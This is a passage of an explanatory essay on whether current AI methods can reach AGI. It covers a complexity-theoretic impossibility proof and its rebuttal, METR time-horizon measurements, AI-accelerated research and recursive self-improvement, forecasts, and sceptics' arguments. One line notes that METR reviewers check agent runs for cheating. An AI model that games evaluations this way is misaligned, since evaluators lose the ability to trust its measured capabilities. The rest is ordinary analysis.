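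The learning method only has to find such an algorithm with probability at least δ(n), which might be once in 10,000 attempts. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, but they must be "non-negligible", which means that for some fixed number d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. With n = 100 and d = 2, for example, 1/n^d is 0.0001, the margin in the example above. A margin of 1/2^n would be too small, because it eventually falls below 1/n^d for every fixed d.

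The program that describes A also has a maximum length, K, which represents the available memory. This K is unrelated to the complexity K(μ) in Legg and Hutter's formula. Dr. Ingenia can choose any type of program that is at least as expressive as simple neural networks or logical circuits. The result holds even if every candidate program runs quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding a good one. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable under such generous conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

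### The reduction

The proof works by contradiction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that is already known to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver can draw examples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver also receives a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

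- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most k predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, not the success probability δ(n). If n is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, the term added to 1/2 is 1/2^100, so the best program of that size is practically no better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which of the two statements is true.

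This task can be hard even though a perfect program and a coin toss are very different, because the solver sees only examples, and a perfect program may exist without being easy to find. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a theorem from computational complexity by Hirahara (2022), who proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, which had long been an open question.

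Now suppose that someone has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and 0 and 1 as the two possible behaviours, with y as the acceptable one. Random guessing is then right half the time. Set the size limit K equal to k.
2. Run M many times on examples from the problem. Each run produces a program.
3. Test every program on fresh examples and keep the one with the best score.
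4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats chance. If δ(n) is 1/100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If no program of the permitted size beats chance, M cannot produce one, and with enough tests the best score will stay close to one half. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially, so this procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But if the usual assumptions hold, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

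### Why AI systems seem to work

The theorem seems to conflict with the abilities of existing AI systems. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that developers must either use a fast learning method or stop a slow one early, and that by the theorem neither solves AI-by-Learning. The resulting system must therefore be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. It may do well in simple situations, where n is small, but not in situations as complex as those people deal with.

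They also blame weak tests. In their view, researchers tend to treat beating the previous best score as good performance, although the score applies only to a particular dataset and measure. More rigorous tests reveal behaviour quite unlike a person's. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike has not tested it critically enough.

They extend the argument to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, which also have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also think engineers could not avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly make and join all the pieces, they would have a fast way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

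Many AI systems fail when tests get harder, but the theorem sets such a low bar that ordinary failures do not confirm it. A system falls short of the bar only if it does no better than chance, or better by only a negligible margin. A language model's reply to a page of English is usually sensible, whereas a random string of letters almost never is. Success at any particular length does not refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit. For the same reason, NP-hardness alone does not establish that the situations people actually face are too complex to learn from.

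### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out a more basic problem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The same proof would show that computers cannot learn to recognise images, yet by 2012 neural networks had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof stays the same if we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "human behaviour" with "correct label", because the only mathematical fact the proof uses about D is that an efficient program could generate the examples.

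Guerzhoy grants a remote possibility that the networks managed this even though the problem is intractable. He therefore adds a task that is certainly easy, which is to decide whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to average the pixels and compare the result with a cutoff it can learn from examples. This task stays easy however large the images get, so a defender of the proof cannot reply that ImageNet's pictures are too small to count. Either the proof or the way it represents the original claim must be wrong.

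The mistake is that D changes meaning during the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, so the learning method M only has to learn how people behave. In the reduction, they run M on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and those examples can come from any distribution that an efficient program could generate. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on them. The procedure would then give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

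In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require M to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof is then valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable pattern. Researchers have known this since the 1980s. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recounts Leslie Valiant's 1984 observation that it follows from assumptions in cryptography. A pseudorandom function is a short program whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks its secret key. If a fast method could learn to predict the outputs from examples, the function would not be pseudorandom.

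Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a confusion about logical formulas. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find out whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a formula true. The general problem is NP-hard, but it is easy if each condition in the formula involves only two variables, as in "A or B". The general result therefore does not show that a particular formula is hard. In the same way, the hardness of learning arbitrary patterns does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) credits AI and other advances in computing with providing most of the benefits that a proof of P = NP would promise, even without such a proof.

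The same confusion undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make the task easier, but having to learn whatever distribution the data come from may make it far harder, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show otherwise.

### Structure and inductive bias

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learner can use these regularities if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others.

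The "no free lunch" theorems show why a learner needs a prior preference for some rules over others. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm does better than any other. Suppose a learner has to predict a label, 0 or 1, for every string of three binary digits, and has seen the labels of seven of the eight strings. Exactly two rules fit those labels, and they disagree about the eighth string. If both rules are equally likely, every learner has a 50% chance of being right.

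However, real problems are not a random selection from all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems we care about share much of their structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure well. A preference for simple explanations, the Occam's razor used in Legg and Hutter's measure, is enough for learning when the data have a simple explanation.

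The convolutional networks that first did well on ImageNet had a helpful bias of this sort. They apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so what they learn about an edge in one corner also applies in the others. A method without this bias would have to learn about each position separately.

An unsuitable bias can make even a simple rule unlearnable. Suppose someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of 100 binary digits, out of 2^100 possible choices, and labels each string according to whether it has an odd or an even number of 1s in those positions. Developers train neural networks with gradient-based methods, which improve a program through many small adjustments. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, discusses a proof that no such method can learn these rules in polynomial time. Yet if the labels contain no errors, a program that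 treats each example as an equation and applies ordinary algebra can usually find the secret positions from little more than 100 examples.

A proof that one kind of learner fails does not show that all learners fail. Some part of human thought might resist gradient-based training as this rule does, but someone would have to identify that part and show that it does. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right inductive bias for AGI, but he argues that no one has proved the search will fail.

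### Whether the proof can be repaired

Proving a theorem about human behaviour requires a mathematical description of that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the distribution D as what people might do in different situations, but they formally require only that an efficient program could generate the examples. Distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce also meet this requirement. Guerzhoy says a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary in some relevant sense would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not supply one.

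Another approach would be to look for a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from the results. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they usually do such calculations with pen and paper, and a learner that could see the intermediate steps might find the task much easier. Guerzhoy adds that the algorithms people actually carry out may be close to ones already published as computer code, which the training data could include.

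A repaired proof would have to identify an unlearnable part of behaviour that matters for general intelligence. Some behaviour is unlearnable only because the data lack crucial information. For example, no system can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, random, single-use key if the key is missing from the data. A person without the key couldn't predict them either, so this limit does not rule out human-level AI.

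Even if the proof were repaired, it might not apply to AGI as most people define it. AI-by-Learning requires behaviour like a person's, whereas OpenAI's charter and the DeepMind levels define AGI by how well it performs tasks. A chess program can beat every human player without playing the moves a human would. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. A proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people from examples would therefore not rule out their learning to do people's work from other kinds of feedback.

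Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a repaired proof.

### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. The result assumes that fast methods cannot solve every problem in NP, even if they are allowed to make random choices. It also limits the size of the program that the learner may return. Hirahara's theorem does not quite cover learners without such a limit.

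*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives a version of Chalmers's argument from evolution for the opposite conclusion. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable and P ≠ NP, then an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. But as with Chalmers's argument, we can infer little from Earth's history about how much luck was involved. Evolution also did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success does not show that a company could train an AGI from data.

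Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against claims that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who makes such a claim needs a procedure that is sure to find a humanlike AI in a realistic time, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. It can still be reasonable to forecast that AGI is likely, since a forecast doesn't require proof.

Guerzhoy also finds that many other doubts about language models reduce to claims about learning. A sceptic may accept that a computer could have some ability, and that a neural network could represent it, but deny that the network would learn it from a feasible amount of data. No proof settles the matter in either direction, so the best evidence is what trained systems have and have not learned.

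## The case that present methods lead to AGI

The best case for present methods starts from what trained systems have already learned. For years, companies have put more computing power, data and research into training neural networks, and the networks have improved fairly steadily. The improvements have spread from language to programming and mathematics, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. People who find this persuasive see no sign that increasing these inputs will soon stop improving the networks, so they expect the same methods to reach AGI.

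The argument is an induction from past progress, so it cannot prove its conclusion. Its strength depends on how steady that progress has been and whether it has extended to the kinds of work a general intelligence would have to do.

### What more computing power buys

Developers rely on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are wary of most AGI forecasts. But they think that scaling laws, along with trends in computing hardware and investment, help predict what comes next.

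Steady improvement requires exponential growth in inputs such as computing power. If every tenfold increase in computing power cut a model's prediction errors by 10%, a thousandfold increase would still leave 73% of the original errors. Developers have sustained exponential growth in computing power so far. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind leading models was growing four to five times a year, or about tenfold every year and a half.

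Nobody can tell from a model's prediction error alone which jobs it can do. The best-known attempt to connect progress in AI to work is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

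1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
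4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

If t is the length of a task and h is the model's time horizon, one way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is one half for any β. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 1. It would then succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

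The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may do much better on some two-hour tasks than on others. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not amount to a day of an experienced employee's work.

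### From one hour to 27

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models in March 2025, has a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of five hours and twenty minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for the next version, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

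The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR therefore added longer tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

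Earlier estimates of the pace depended a good deal on the starting date. In January, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure does not yet show the predicted slowdown.

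Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast, although the tasks had become harder and the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

### Extending the trend

A full-time working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. If horizons start at 27 hours and keep doubling every 3.6 months, the time needed to reach each is:

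- working month: log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.63 doublings, and 2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months
- working year: log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.21 doublings, and 6.21 × 3.6 ≈ 22 months

Counted from November 2026, models would reach month-long tasks around September 2027 and year-long tasks in the autumn of 2028. METR's slower estimates of the pace give later dates:

| Doubling time | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
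|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 11 months | 27 months |
| 6.5 months (2019 to 2025) | 17 months | 40 months |

An error in the starting horizon affects the projected dates less than an error in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates above by about four months.

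The extrapolation also uses a success rate of 50%, which few employers would accept. With β equal to 1, as in the example above, a model's horizon at 80% reliability is a quarter of its horizon at 50%. Models would therefore reach any given task length at 80% reliability two doublings, or about seven months, after reaching it at 50%. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a stricter standard, at least up to 80%, would delay the dates without changing the trend. METR has too few suitable tasks to measure horizons at 99% reliability.

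Nothing guarantees that the trend will continue. METR prefers an exponential curve to one that levels off because it has seen no evidence of slowing. But a curve that levels off also looks exponential early on, when small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings.

It is also unclear what the growth in time horizons measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth probably came from this easier range, but the growth since March 2025 did not, because it started at about an hour.

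Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of a thermometer. The horizon's exponential growth in hours therefore doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially. Someone could accept the whole extrapolation and conclude only that models will soon do very long software tasks.

### Whether the gains spread to other work

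METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

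This unevenness need not stop present methods from reaching AGI. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter than the horizon for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is only two years at the current pace. But that assumes the weak areas are improving as quickly as the strong ones.

There is some evidence against this assumption. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* identifies a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. There may have been no such speed-up in subjects where answers are harder to check.

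METR's newer tests include work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that models were asked to design evaluations of AI and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation.

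Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capability. These results show that progress in judgement is well behind progress in software, though not that it has stopped. Nobody has yet measured the pace of progress in judgement as precisely.

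### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The most striking recent successes are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. A simple formula estimates the number of primes below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in that estimate.

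Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work on the proof, starting with an easier version of the setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The result therefore does not show that a model could have found the proof alone. But generations of mathematicians had failed without such help, and supplying a missing idea takes more than routine calculation.

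In September, OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on that problem on the same day as the Riemann announcement.

These results count against the view that present methods only recombine what people already know, since nobody knew these proofs. They are weaker evidence of generality, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, which makes mathematics unusually favourable to systems that learn from feedback. A doctor or a manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, or never find out.

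### AI systems that speed up AI research

If AI can do AI research, its weaknesses elsewhere may matter less, because automated researchers could work on removing them. The evidence that AI has begun to do this research comes mainly from its developers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success ranged by type of task from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

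A 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own research, compared with 27 hours on METR's tests. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the people differ, and the models may too. Still, the gap is consistent with METR's warning that real work is messier than its tests and that experienced staff work faster than newcomers. If horizons on OpenAI's tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, the ninefold gap (3.2 doublings) would put them a little under a year behind METR's.

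METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also reports a small pilot experiment, in which participants were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had only one task, and because it compared two AI systems with each other, it does not show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

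METR's assessment of Anthropic is the broadest, and drew on extensive access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its main conclusions. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

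Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is better evidence than a company's own statement, because METR saw the evidence and published its doubts, but readers have to trust its central judgement.

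A doubling of speed might be a one-off gain or the start of a runaway process. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

The strength of the loop affects whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first step of improvement takes 12 months and each later step takes 80% as long as the one before. The steps take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into 60 months. But if each step takes 25% longer than the last because good ideas get harder to find, progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

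Davidson concludes from METR's findings that full automation of AI research is considerably closer than he had thought. He is less sure that it would set off an intelligence explosion. A twofold speed-up without more computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and some methods may work only in very large training runs.

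A system that automates AI research might still be unable to do most other jobs, so the case for AGI also depends on automated researchers finding whatever is missing. Defenders of the case expect this to happen. It may, but it would then be unclear whether the result came from present methods or from new ones that AI had discovered.

Some people inside the companies take the acceleration seriously enough to want to slow it down. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI described in September how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

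### Forecasts and how people make them

Some forecasters estimate the date of AGI by surveying experts or running prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. Others build models to estimate how much computing power AGI would need and when developers will have it. The post on tenfold growth instead extends the trend in time horizons. Individuals also weigh the evidence informally.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate on Patel's podcast later that month, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than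 any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts concern different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | AGI | About 2029 (median) |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Markets and computing-power models, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI | 2030s (central estimates) |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
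| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |

The survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, appeared in a journal in October 2025, and early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues described it as the most recent large expert survey. But the researchers surveyed gave their answers in 2023, before almost all the progress described above. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, in 2022, and their median forecast for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier.

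The 69-year gap between the survey's two medians is hard to explain by differences in ability alone, because a machine that outperformed people at every task could do every job. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but the respondents probably didn't mean to allow seven decades for this. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The median of 2047 is therefore much less precise than it looks.

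Forecasts of every kind have moved earlier, but they still differ too much on the date to form a near-consensus that AGI will arrive within a few years. The survey is too old to show what researchers think now, so it cannot establish a consensus on late dates either. Erdil's forecast is better evidence of disagreement because it dates from the same month as Patel's and followed the same results.

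Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions. They disagree about timing, and some doubt that current approaches can produce AGI at all.

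## The case that present methods do not lead to AGI

Sceptics about present methods think general intelligence requires something that neural networks will not acquire through more data, computing power and practice. They can accept the measurements of progress and still expect the improvement to stop short of AGI, however fast it has been. They need not think AGI is impossible, or even far off.

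### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused optimists about AI of a "first step fallacy", which meant treating an early success as the first step on a continuous route to a distant goal without showing that the route existed. Dreyfus (2012) repeated the charge in *A History of First Step Fallacies* and compared the optimists to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing. In a familiar variant, someone tries to reach the moon by climbing a tree and makes steady progress until they get to the top.

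Dreyfus points out that calling something a first step already implies a successful last step. Anyone who calls a chatbot "a step towards AGI" has assumed that there is a path from the chatbot to AGI.

The fallacy can still lead to a true conclusion. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and it really was a first step towards the non-stop flight that two airmen made across the Atlantic sixteen years later. But aeroplanes also flew higher for decades without bringing anyone much closer to landing on the moon, because wings and propellers need air. Someone who knew how propellers worked could have explained this limit, which a graph of altitude records would not have revealed. Similarly, a sceptic about AI who can identify what present methods lack has a much better argument than one who only observes that trends sometimes end.

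Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible. That claim is hard to maintain now if AGI means matching people at what they do on a computer, because anyone can count the tasks machines already do. The other tasks may still need a different method.

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that progress in any single domain is also progress towards general intelligence. Deep Blue is a counterexample, since making it better at chess brought it no closer to holding a conversation. Another fallacy comes from the words researchers use. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report,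 includes Mitchell's example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally describe the program as "reading", and then assume without checking that it does much the same thing as a human reader.

The point about the continuum applies less well to language models than to Deep Blue, because language models have gained breadth as well as skill. One model can translate, write code and work on proofs. Mitchell also listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved much harder to build than many people expected. Within two years millions of people were holding fluent conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody yet sells a robot that can take over the housework in an ordinary home.

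In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked whether the field is climbing the right hill. A climber who only goes up will get stuck at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a higher one across the valley. Similarly, researchers might have to abandon a method that scores best on benchmarks for one that does worse at first but could eventually lead further.

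Bender and Koller doubted that a system could learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus, which has never seen a bear or a stick, cannot give a useful answer. Today's language models give sensible advice about bears, so the prediction about behaviour has not held up well. Whether the models understand the advice is a separate question, the one Searle raised.

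### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the non-profit ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that his field should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it is. Developers can get almost any skill out of a machine if they give it enough practice, so a high level of skill does not show much intelligence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

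AlphaGo Zero played Go superbly but, by Chollet's standard, learned it slowly. It played five million practice games, more than thirty times the 146,000 that a person would play at ten games a day for 40 years.

Chollet used to think that language models were leading the field away from AGI. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, 2026). He is more optimistic now. ARC Prize's latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. His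 change of view is stronger evidence than praise from an enthusiast, because he had designed the benchmarks to expose the weakness he saw in these systems.

A narrower form of the objection still holds. Astra may learn a new game in few moves, but only after an enormous amount of training. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, whereas developers train leading models on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. This does not matter to most users, who do not pay separately for the earlier training and care only how quickly the finished model learns their task. But it does matter when the training data contain little that resembles the task, as with a craft that people teach by demonstration and rarely write about.

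### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun considers language models useful but does not think they will lead to real intelligence. He developed the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and spent 12 years at Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left to start a company called AMI, with about $1 billion of initial funding. AMI is building "world models", an approach he set out in 2022. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. A robot with a good one could compare the likely results of pushing, lifting or leaving a cup at the edge of a table before touching it.

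LeCun restated his case in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but he said most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, or a robot that can do a new task without training.

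In another interview that autumn, reported in 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. He has often supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry something like two megabytes a second, which gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes.

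A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about three bytes each, is also trained on about 10^14 bytes of data. So by the age of four, a child has received about as much data through its eyes as a large model gets from its training text.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Most visual input repeats what the eye received a moment before, so equal numbers of bytes do not contain equal amounts to learn. Children who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence, although they have touch, hearing and movement, which a text-only model lacks. LeCun's conclusion concerns training on text alone, but developers now also train their leading models on images and let them act as agents and learn from the results, though mostly inside software.

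The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, gives a more measured version of the argument in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The report observes that texts leave out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and that an agent cannot learn how to act just by watching videos. Agents with bodies can test their beliefs about cause and effect by intervening. But the report says a body is not strictly necessary for this, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied systems with human-level ability.

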